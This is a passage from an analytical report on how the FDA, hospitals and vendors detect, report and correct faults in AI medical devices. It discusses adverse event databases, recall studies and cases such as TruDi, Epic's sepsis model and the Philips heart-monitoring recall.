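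The FDA says it reviews every report it receives. It receives two million a year, or more than 5,000 a day. According to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025), nearly 30% of the reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022 were late or had missing or invalid dates. The agency has also lost some of the people best able to recognise a pattern in AI failures. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, 2026) cited current and former FDA scientists who said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. Their work included testing whether a device's performance got worse over time. A health department spokesperson said the FDA was still recruiting people with AI expertise.

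### The move from MAUDE to AEMS

The public has read these reports in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, for more than 25 years. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace MAUDE and the separate databases for drugs, vaccines, food and other products. The FDA said that AEMS would contain reports on all of these products by the end of May.

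The FDA missed that date for devices. Its *eMDR System Enhancements* schedules a second test of the new system for device reports on 8 June and the switch itself on 27 July, after a shutdown of almost five days. Chen wrote on 4 June that the old device records had already moved, but in late July the FDA's data page still listed this as due to happen during 2026. On 18 August a news service published The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), so people were still getting new data from MAUDE after the planned switch. It isn't clear whether the FDA has finished the move.

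The main benefit of AEMS is that the FDA intends to publish reports as they come in. The agency's announcement contrasted this with quarterly publication, but that was the schedule for drug reports. MAUDE was already updated monthly, so device reports should appear at most a few weeks sooner.

AEMS should also be easier to search. MAUDE covers only the last ten years and returns no more than 500 results at a time. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, add that users can search only a fraction of the fields they can see in a report. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized*, expected AEMS to offer device reports going back to 1986 and to draw charts automatically, if the device section worked like the one for drugs. The firm also warned companies that outsiders could misread these charts.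 This worry is reasonable, since readers could mistake a rise in reports for a rise in danger.

The duty to report, the format of the reports and the electronic address to which companies send them all stay the same. The data also have the same weaknesses. The FDA warns AEMS users about duplicates, missing information and unverified claims, and tells them not to calculate how often an event occurs from the number of reports. Faster publication could help someone notice a few weeks earlier that a cluster of sepsis alarms had failed to sound, but only if hospitals and manufacturers report the failures.

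### The first 943 reports on AI devices

Babic and colleagues were the first to systematically assess how the FDA monitors AI devices after release. They matched the agency's list of AI devices with MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023, which yielded 823 devices and 943 reports.

Two products accounted for 63% of the reports, and neither recommends a treatment. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319, mostly for naming the wrong microbe. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitoring system, which shows readings in a phone app, had 275, mainly for incorrect readings.

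Babic and colleagues put the concentration even higher, writing that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But by their own table, four devices could account for at most 82%. The table sorts the reports by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. Four devices can't belong to more than four codes, and the four codes with the most reports cover 776 of the 943.

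Even at 82%, the concentration of reports makes it hard to learn much about AI devices in general. The products with the most reports aren't necessarily the worst. People with diabetes may check their blood sugar several times a day, so a glucose monitor has many chances to produce a complaint. Babic and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most reports may be the most careful about reporting. Some of the glucose reports described user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

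A few reports about one product can matter more than many about another. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, so it would rank near the bottom by count. In both cases, the system reportedly failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered severe harm, but another such failure could kill someone.

#### Missing details

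No report in the sample gave the location of the event. The field was blank in 369 reports and contained "No information" in the other 574. This may be partly because the location field is in a section of the form meant for hospitals and importers. Manufacturers file most reports and may have nothing to enter there. The location was also missing from 90% of reports on medical devices overall.

Other gaps were more common in the AI reports than overall. The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% overall, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. Babic and colleagues also say that 73% of the AI reports didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% overall, although their counts for the AI reports give 65% (610 of 943).

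These details are particularly useful for AI because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. If ten reports describe missed heart attacks and all come from emergency departments, the model may have been trained on a different kind of patient. A reader can't see this pattern if the reports omit locations. Manufacturers sometimes can't get the missing details. DarioHealth noted in one report that the user had refused to help troubleshoot the problem, and another report recorded several unanswered attempts to contact the user.

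#### Malfunctions, injuries and two deaths

About 91% of the AI reports were coded as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports for other devices. Another 9% of the AI reports were injuries. Two people died, both users of the glucose monitor.

The monitor probably caused neither death. In November 2018 a user's wife called the company to report her husband's death, which later proved unrelated to the device. In February 2019 another user's spouse reported a death, but said that the user had many health problems and did not indicate that the device was involved. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* tells reporters to use the death code only if they believe the device was, or may have been, a factor. The database's two death reports for AI devices over 14 years were therefore probably both miscoded.

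This is not good evidence that AI devices killed nobody, because doctors may not connect a death with the software.

Babic and colleagues give another example of what they consider a misleading code. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, which uses scans to assess blood flow to the heart. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong and urgently sent the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, then concluded that an analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked properly. Babic and colleagues argue that the code "injury" was therefore inaccurate.

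The code still seems defensible, because the regulation covers user error and the patient received a false all-clear either way. The example is better evidence that a code can't show whether a person or an algorithm made the mistake. Also, no one independent checked HeartFlow's conclusion before it went into the database.

Other failures may produce no reports at all. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it.

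### Why a single patient can't reveal a bad risk score

Reports describe individual events, but some faults exist only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because its estimate left a 20% chance of no disease.

Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. If the estimates were right, about 80 would have it. The standard deviation would be 4 (√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2)), so nearly all groups of 100 would have between 70 and 90 ill patients. Thirty is more than 12 standard deviations too low. The device is badly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match how often people have the disease.

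Any complaints would come from the doctors of the 70 healthy patients, each of whom could report that the device had predicted a disease the patient didn't have. But one in five patients would get such a prediction even if the device were perfect.

Collecting all 70 reports wouldn't solve the problem, because a perfectly calibrated device would also produce 70 such patients if it gave 350 people a score of 80% (350 × 0.2 = 70). To tell the two devices apart, the FDA would need to know whether the 70 came from 100 patients or 350, and MAUDE doesn't contain this denominator.

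A hospital could find a fault this large from only ten patients with a score of 80%, as long as it followed up all ten, including those whose results nobody complained about. If the scores are right, the chance that three or fewer of the ten would have the disease is less than one in 1,000. Smaller errors take more data to detect. If 70 of the 100 patients had the disease instead of 80, the result would be 2.5 standard deviations below the expected number, which is suspicious but could occasionally happen by chance.

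Some AI errors are visible in a single case. One image is enough to show that software has labeled a fetus's leg as an arm, for example. Individual reports are therefore much more useful for wrong labels, missing alerts and crashes than for risk scores. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send regular updates on how their devices perform, which would at least give the FDA some information about groups of patients.

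### What caused the reported problems

Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, classified the problems in 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on devices that use machine learning. In 82% of the reports, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. A manufacturer that checked only its algorithm would have missed most of these problems.

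About 16% of the reports described harm to a patient, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. Lyell and colleagues attributed 93% of the problems to the device, including its data, and 7% to how people used it. Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to cause harm. These figures imply that roughly half of the use problems harmed someone, compared with about one in eight of the device problems.

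The 7% represents only about 19 reports, so the estimate is rough. The difference may also come partly from what people choose to report. A manufacturer may report a crash that hurt nobody, because the rules cover dangerous malfunctions, but a doctor's harmless misreading of a correct result involves no malfunction and probably goes unreported. Harmless user mistakes would then be missing from the data, which would make user mistakes in general look more dangerous than they are.

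Finding the cause also depends on what the reporter wrote. Handley and colleagues (2024), a team at MedStar Health that included Raj Ratwani, examined this directly in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and tried to decide whether the AI might have contributed:

| AI's possible role | Reports | Share |
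|---|---|---|
| May have contributed | 108 | 25% |
| Not enough information to tell | 148 | 35% |
| No apparent role | 173 | 40% |

The AI may have contributed to anywhere from 25% of the events, if it had no role in any of the unclear cases, to 60%, if it had a role in all of them. A regulator would want a much narrower range before deciding whether AI was making devices less safe. The researchers also already knew that the devices in these reports contained AI. Someone starting with all the reports in MAUDE would first have to find the ones about such devices.

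A more recent count by Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Some reports may leave out the software's part in an error, and some that mention software might concern a fault such as a frozen screen, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how often AI caused the problem.

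One of the clearest reports in the Reuters investigation concerned Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses. In June 2025 somebody told the FDA that the software's AI algorithm was faulty and attached the wrong labels to body parts. The report mentioned no harm. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes the software, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. The company may be right, but the lack of a request is weak evidence of that, since the FDA receives thousands of reports every day.

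How a report is interpreted can depend heavily on the manufacturer's own investigation. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors with AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the others on the way data were displayed, and had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". It would not fully explain each case, and the public reports don't settle whether the AI failed 16 times or once.

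### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The best-known reports on an AI device concern TruDi, a guidance system for sinus surgery. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head and doesn't recommend treatments. A wrong position can lead to an injury within seconds, so TruDi's errors should be easier to notice than bad advice about a drug, which may not cause harm for weeks.

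Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports on it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events after the change. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after TruDi showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one reported case, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another, the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull.

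Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. One alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and rushed it to market. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order kept it from seeing some of the evidence.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. It said the reports showed only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. A device report can't prove more than that, even when the device really is dangerous.

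#### Does the increase point to the AI?

Reports arrived roughly nine times as fast after Acclarent added the AI, going from eight in three years to 100 in about four years. Several things besides worse software could explain the increase.

The most important alternative explanation for the increase in reports is that surgeons may have used TruDi more after AI was added. Nobody has published the number of operations before and after that change. If surgeons used it nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would have stayed the same. Use of a new device often grows for several years, and Acclarent was promoting the AI version as a major advance. The earlier period also included 2020, when hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations because of the pandemic.

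The FDA also received many more reports about devices of every kind, perhaps because people became more likely to report problems. Its files average about 1.3 million device records a year for 2018 to 2020 and 2.7 million a year for 2022 to 2025. If reports on TruDi had doubled too, there would have been about 22 after the change. The actual number was much higher, and TruDi's use would have had to grow about four and a half times to explain the rest of the increase.

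Lawsuits can also produce reports. When a patient sues, the manufacturer learns about the alleged injury and may have to report it, even if the surgeon never did. Publicity about the case may then prompt other people to file reports, and several people may report the same incident. But Reuters described only two lawsuits, so they could directly account for only a few of the 100 reports.

The number of injuries rose from one to at least 10. People are less likely to overlook a punctured skull than a software glitch, so the injury count probably misses fewer events than the total does, but one injury is a very poor baseline. Even if the true average for a three-year period were four injuries, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing one or none.

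The two strokes are also less informative than they first appear, because the same surgeon performed both operations. His technique, the choice of patients or the hospital's equipment setup could have contributed to both. But he may have had two cases simply because he used TruDi more than most surgeons. He had worked as a paid consultant to Acclarent and, according to one of the lawsuits, warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI. Reuters could not establish whether he did.

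Even if TruDi became more dangerous, the AI might not be the reason. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the alleged injuries involved the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software or another change in the same update could have interfered with the tracking. It's also possible that the tracking had always been faulty and more surgeons were now able to discover it.

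The increase is large enough to justify a serious investigation, but it doesn't show that the AI injured anyone. Investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version of the software and which functions they used. They would also need recordings of where TruDi showed the instruments on screen, to compare with where the injuries occurred. None of this is in the public reports, although the manufacturer and the hospitals may have some of it.

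## Corrections, recalls, shutdowns and penalties

A report to the FDA doesn't by itself change what a piece of software recommends. Somebody has to override the advice, switch the software off, correct it or punish the people responsible. Different people hold these powers, and some of the powers fall away if the software isn't legally a medical device:

| Who acts | What they can do | Whom it protects | If the software is not a device |
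|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Override the advice | One patient | Still possible |
| Hospital | Switch the software off or change its alert threshold | Its own patients | Still possible |
| Vendor | Correct the software and warn customers | Patients of every customer | Still possible, but with no duty to tell the FDA |
| FDA | Classify a recall, warn users, send a warning letter or order a recall | Patients across the country | Only if the FDA can show that the software is a device after all |
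| Prosecutors | Seek fines, repayment and changes in conduct | Mainly future patients | Still possible if the company broke another law |

A clinician's override is usually the fastest correction, but the software will give the same bad advice about the next patient. A hospital can protect all its patients at once, sometimes without giving up the software. For example, hospitals set the alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model themselves (MedCity News, 2021), so they can raise it if there are too many false alarms. If the model itself is at fault, the hospital usually needs the vendor to repair it.

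The FDA can dispute a company's claim that its product isn't a device. Covington (2025) describes a warning letter about blood pressure software that its maker considered a general wellness product. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", and soon afterwards it warned the public not to use unauthorised blood pressure devices. It could make a similar argument about decision support that fails one of the four legal criteria. It would only have to change its policy to act on software that is already legally a device but that it has chosen not to regulate, such as a tool that recommends an antibiotic when only one is appropriate.

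A warning letter can be expensive for a company even though it carries no fine. In May 2023 the FDA sent one to iRhythm Technologies, accusing it of marketing a heart monitor for uses the agency had not cleared. Within days, law firms were looking into whether the company had properly informed its investors, according to RAPS (2023). Prosecutors can take much stronger action, as Practice Fusion's $145 million settlement over its opioid alert and other conduct showed. The laws against kickbacks and false claims apply whether or not the software is a medical device, but most unsafe recommendations involve no crime or fraud.

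### Michigan's sepsis alarm in the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from Epic's sepsis model, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained that there were too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. Karandeep Singh, one of the paper's authors, chaired that committee and also worked on the Michigan studies of the model's accuracy.

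The reported cause was drift, also called dataset shift. Fever had been a reasonable sign of bacterial sepsis, but it became less reliable because the new virus also caused fevers.

Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious", but the evidence for that is limited. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case at each of four health systems, including Michigan. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients, and the missing patients were mostly healthier. If none of them would have set off an alert and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to about 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The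 remaining patients may have been sicker, or the model may have been mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis. The study didn't measure the model's accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Stopping the alerts was sensible because nurses had told the hospital that they couldn't keep up with them. Many hospitals had also built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment. But the model had been catching about a third of sepsis patients, and the shutdown might have delayed antibiotics for some of them.

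The hospital seems to have restarted the alerts at some point. In the University of Michigan's announcement, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh said, "We use an alerting threshold of 6 at Michigan Medicine". None of these accounts covers when the alerts came back or what the committee checked first. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently before using it in a new setting, while staff compare its scores with what happens to patients. The same test would suit a model returning after a shutdown.

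### How a software recall works

Michigan could act alone because it only had to protect its own patients. When a fault affects many hospitals and the software is a device, the usual remedy is a recall. A recalled device may stay in place. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* distinguishes a removal, which takes the device away, from a correction, which repairs, adjusts or relabels it where it is. For software, a correction is often an update.

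Suppose a vendor finds that its stroke detector ignores scans from one model of scanner. The recall would go roughly like this:

1. The vendor investigates the fault and decides whether it poses a risk to health.
2. It writes to its customers, identifying the affected versions and explaining the hazard and what to do, such as reading those scans without the software until the update arrives.
3. It reports the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it.
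4. The FDA evaluates the danger, gives the recall a class and reviews the vendor's plan. The vendor doesn't have to wait for this before it begins.
5. Hospitals install the update and tell the vendor that they have done so. The vendor chases those that don't reply.
6. The vendor contacts some or all customers to check that they received the notice and acted on it, and sends the FDA progress reports, generally every two to four weeks.
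7. The FDA ends the recall once it decides that the vendor has made all reasonable efforts.

In the first step, the vendor must report a correction that reduces a risk to health, even if user error caused the problem, but need not report an update that only improves performance. If a new version of the stroke detector misses fewer strokes, the vendor could describe it as either a correction or an improvement. If the vendor wrongly treats it as an improvement, hospitals would receive no recall letter and have no reason to look back at the patients they had already scanned.

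The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or serious harm is possible but unlikely. In Class III, the device is unlikely to harm anyone, and the company only has to keep a record. The FDA's classes for devices run the other way, with Class III the riskiest. The recall class describes how bad the consequences could be for a patient. It doesn't measure how many patients received unsafe advice.

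The check in step six can be very light. The recall plan sets its level on a scale from A to E. The vendor contacts every customer at level A, 10% at C, 2% at D and none at E. At level D, a vendor with 500 hospitals would contact ten of them, and the check would not show whether the other 490 had installed the update.

#### How much the FDA does

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 medical device recalls from October 2019 to September 2024 (*Medical Device Recalls*, 2025). Manufacturers found the problem in 3,788 cases (96%), and the FDA found it in 145. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has ordered four since Congress gave it the power in 1990, the last in 1992. Those four were for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and none involved AI.

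Manufacturers may cooperate because the FDA could order a recall, so the power may have an effect even when the FDA doesn't use it. But getting a manufacturer to cooperate can be slow. In the one case where the FDA requested a recall, it first asked the manufacturer to take unapproved diagnostic devices off the market in November 2022, and the recall began in August 2023. FDA officials told GAO that in certain recalls they can't make manufacturers follow their recommendations for carrying out the recall.

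Closing a recall is slower still. The FDA aims to do so within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but it missed this target 73.9% of the time, according to a summary of GAO's findings by CEPR, a think tank. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the average for Class I recalls was 263 business days, or about a year. These delays matter mainly when hospitals haven't yet installed the fix. GAO also found that, for lack of staff, the FDA often skips in-person checks and doesn't review manufacturers' progress reports. In those cases, the only evidence that hospitals have corrected the software comes from the manufacturer.

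### The Philips heart-monitoring recall

Philips runs a service for people who may have an irregular heartbeat. The patient wears a patch at home, software picks out suspicious stretches of the heart recording, and a technician reviews them and alerts the patient's doctor if necessary. Between July 2022 and July 2024, the software failed to send some of these events to the technicians. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* explains that some were serious enough to warrant alerting the doctor, including ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and pauses in the heartbeat.

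An algorithm had identified at least some of the events, but another part of the system failed to pass them on. The public records don't suggest that AI misread the recordings. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes the failure to a step called "Secondary Analysis", which was off when it should have been on. It lists the cause as "use error", a finding the agency can still revise. Philips (2025) called the problem a "software configuration issue". Neither document states whether the software uses machine learning, but retraining the algorithm wouldn't have helped either way.

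The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. The problem may not have caused all of this harm, since a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm might have died even if the doctor had received an alert. The true number could also be higher. If a doctor never learned that a patient had atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes, and the patient then had a stroke, neither of them had any reason to blame the monitoring service.

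Philips said it found the problem through its own monitoring of the product and acted fast, but the dates make its speed debatable. The affected recordings end in July 2024, and the FDA's record shows that Philips wrote to customers on 18 December. The recall may have started earlier, since MedTech Dive, citing the FDA's database at the time, gave the date as 20 November, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* also reported that Philips alerted providers in November. Doctors therefore waited four or five months after the fault ended to be told. Philips may have spent some of that time identifying the affected patients, and it hasn't published when it first noticed the fault.

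The FDA's record lists 41,282 customers and a single copy of the software, run by Philips. This made the fault easy to correct for all of them at once, without anyone having to install anything, but it also meant one wrong setting could affect customers across the country for two years.

### Three studies of recalled AI devices

Philips's case doesn't show how common such recalls are, but three studies have counted recalls of AI devices. All three started from the FDA's list of these products, so they cover many of the same devices and their results aren't independent.

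Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for another 44. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

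Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because most AI devices are new and haven't had time for a late recall. Their survival analysis allows for this and still shows an early peak, with about 3.4% of devices having a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two. They report that 59% of recalls were unresolved, but an unresolved recall may just be waiting for the FDA to close the file. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

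*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also searched for adverse event reports and recalls involving the 691 devices it studied. By November 2024, 36 devices (5.2%) had at least one adverse event report, and manufacturers had recalled 40 (5.8%) a total of 113 times. The researchers attributed 75% of the recalls to software. One product could show a different patient's images when a doctor compared scans, another had low sensitivity that delayed diagnoses, and a third displayed the wrong reference ranges. Some recalls were unrelated to AI, such as those for lubricating grease that left marks on head images.

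Devices with adverse event reports were more likely to be recalled (14 of 36, or 39%) than devices without them (26 of 655, or 4%). But 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no reports. Their makers may have found the faults by other means, such as internal testing, in which case a regulator that waited for reports of injuries or malfunctions would have had no warning. The researchers' search may also have missed some reports.

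*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and modelled the time from authorisation to recall. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The raw figures support Lee and colleagues. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study, 2.6% of those that had one, and 7.2% of those for which the FDA's documents didn't make clear whether there was one.

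Most of that difference disappears in the full model. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing. Missing information raised the hazard of a recall (the rate of recalls over time) by a factor of 1.39, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the factor was above one. The statistical method is designed to pull weak associations towards zero, so it may understate the benefit of clinical studies, and the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none.

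In the study, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, such as a scanner, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Products with hardware have more parts that can fail, so recalls of "AI devices" are a poor guide to how often AI gives bad advice.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls, but their counts give this little support. Use problems had been reported for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and unexpected output for 10. The model also doesn't appear to separate reports that came before a recall from those that came after, and some people may have reported a problem only because the recall letter told them about it.

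*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, attributes half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software. The paper notes that manufacturers do most of this root-cause analysis themselves. It's hard to know how many would blame a user for an error caused by a confusing screen.

### Worse products or more watchful makers

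A recall is good evidence that a product had a fault, but much weaker evidence that the product was worse than its competitors, because a company that never looks for faults will rarely recall anything.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But these companies may also have more customers to complain, larger departments to handle complaints and more to lose if they hide a problem. None of the three studies had data on how often hospitals used each device.

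The link between recalls and missing clinical validation is harder to explain by companies' watchfulness. A company that skipped clinical testing doesn't seem especially likely to monitor its product carefully after release, so if anything it should issue too few recalls. The link could still reflect the kind of product, since a scanner with a small AI feature may reach the market without a clinical study and then be recalled for a mechanical fault. Reported studies also aren't always informative. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the list of devices for Ren and colleagues, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical performance study, but only four of those 13 had any details of the study's design.

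*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) describes software that predicts which AI devices manufacturers will recall. The number of patients in a device's clinical trials influenced the software's predictions most. Its developers present this as agreement between two independent methods. The methods differ, but they trained the software on Lee and colleagues' data, so any bias in who recalls devices would affect both methods.

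Philips says it found the fault in its heart monitors itself. But an investigation described by ProPublica found that the company received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines for sleep apnoea before it began a recall, and did not pass them on to the FDA. Anyone who had judged those machines by their recall record before then would have thought them safe. It would be fairer to judge a company by the time between the first credible complaint and its warning to customers, but that requires the company's complaint files, which are rarely public.

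### After the fix

Correcting the software protects future patients but doesn't help people who have already received bad advice, some of whom may still have an untreated illness. Philips offered to analyse the old heart recordings again, but only if a clinician asked. The clinician had to log in to a website, look through a list of affected patients and choose which ones to include. Any urgent problems found in the new analysis appeared in a summary report instead of going through the usual channel for urgent alerts. Philips left it to doctors to contact their patients.

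One argument for this arrangement is that a doctor knows whether the patient has already been treated and can explain what an abnormal rhythm means. FDA officials have also acknowledged that telling patients about recalls is difficult. But a patient would hear nothing if the doctor had retired or put the letter aside. The FDA still listed the recall as open in April 2026, 16 months after the letter, and its public record doesn't show how many patients had their recordings analysed again. The standard progress report for a recall doesn't require that number either, but counts the customers who replied and the products they corrected.

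Philips knew whose recordings it had. A hospital that discovers an error in a dosing alert would need to know which patients' doctors saw the alert, which software version produced it and what the doctors then prescribed. If the hospital kept only the final prescriptions, it can't tell which patients to call back.

When a hospital switches off a model on its own, other hospitals may not hear about the problem at all. A device recall reaches every customer on the vendor's list, and the FDA publishes recalls each week, but no comparable system exists for a hospital's own shutdown. Alerts from Epic's model had surged at other hospitals too, but Finlayson and colleagues' letter appeared 15 months after Michigan stopped the alerts, and the study of 24 hospitals came out four months after that. Michigan may well have told Epic or colleagues elsewhere privately. A small hospital without such contacts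 would have had to notice the surge itself, in the first weeks of a pandemic.

Confirming that a fix was installed also doesn't show that it works. The FDA's effectiveness checks verify that customers received the notice and took the recommended action, so a hospital could pass even if its updated stroke detector still missed strokes on the same scans. To test the fix, the vendor or hospital would have to run the new version on the missed scans, and also on scans the old version had read correctly, in case the update had broken something else. One product in the benefit-risk study had 27 recalls, and the published list doesn't show whether any of them corrected an earlier fix.

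## How long unsafe advice goes undetected

Philips's heart-monitoring software failed to pass on dangerous rhythms for two years, and doctors waited another four or five months to hear about it. A delay like this has four parts:

1. Fault to notice: the time until someone first sees that the advice is wrong or missing.
2. Notice to report: the time until that person tells someone who can act.
3. Report to pattern: the time until someone recognises that the software is at fault, usually by comparing several reports.
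4. Pattern to correction: the time until someone repairs the software, restricts it or switches it off.

Suppose an update breaks a dosing alert on 1 March. A pharmacist spots a wrong dose on 10 March and reports it on 12 March. On 1 June an analyst at a patient safety organisation connects the report with four others, and the vendor repairs the alert on 20 June. The alert is broken for 111 days. It takes 9 days to spot the wrong dose, 2 to report it, 81 to connect the reports and 19 to repair the alert, so an instant repair would have shortened the total by only 19 days.

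### Delays in the known cases

Published accounts of real cases give only some of the dates, so a cell is blank where at least one date is unknown. The last column gives the time from the start of the fault to its correction.

| Case | Fault to notice | Notice to report | Report to pattern | Pattern to correction | Whole delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion's opioid alert | None | | | | 33 months |
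| Watson for Oncology | | | | | |
| Babylon's symptom checker | | | Up to 3 years | | |
| Epic's first sepsis model (low accuracy) | | | | 17 months | 4 to 5 years |
| Michigan's sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | | | | | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Algorithm that mistook cost for need | | | | | At least 5 years |
| Philips's heart monitoring | | | | | About 2 years |
| ChatGPT Health and emergencies | Up to 47 days | | | | |

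Watson's row is empty because the leaked slides do not show when the first customer complained. They do show that Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy health chief, had recognised a pattern by 26 June 2017. It is also unclear whether IBM's later releases fixed the advice.

The people who designed Practice Fusion's alert had read the opioid guidelines, so they knew from the start that it didn't follow them. The alert stayed in use for 33 months because the people who knew about the problem didn't want to stop it, and nobody who could have forced them to was aware of it.

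David Watkins, the oncologist who tested Babylon's chatbot, reported the chatbot's faults to the company about three years before it admitted to 20 errors. The company may have recognised the faults sooner without saying so. The British regulator, the MHRA, began analysing safety concerns about the chatbot in 2018, according to Lintern, but didn't tell Watkins until December 2020 that it shared his concerns.

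For Epic's sepsis model, the 17 months run from the first Michigan study in June 2021 to the release of the second version, which Dutta and colleagues date to November 2022. A new version protects patients only at hospitals that install it. Many hospitals were still using the old version four years after the study, so the delay for their patients was much longer than the 17 months in the table.

These cases can't show the typical delay, because they include only faults that somebody found and made public. They leave out undiscovered faults, including any that are still running, which makes delays look shorter than they are. They also leave out many short delays, because a fault that a hospital fixes within an hour rarely makes the news.

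### Late reports from manufacturers

Researchers have measured one part of the delay on a large scale: how often manufacturers miss the usual 30-day deadline for reporting to the FDA. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked 4.4 million first reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022:

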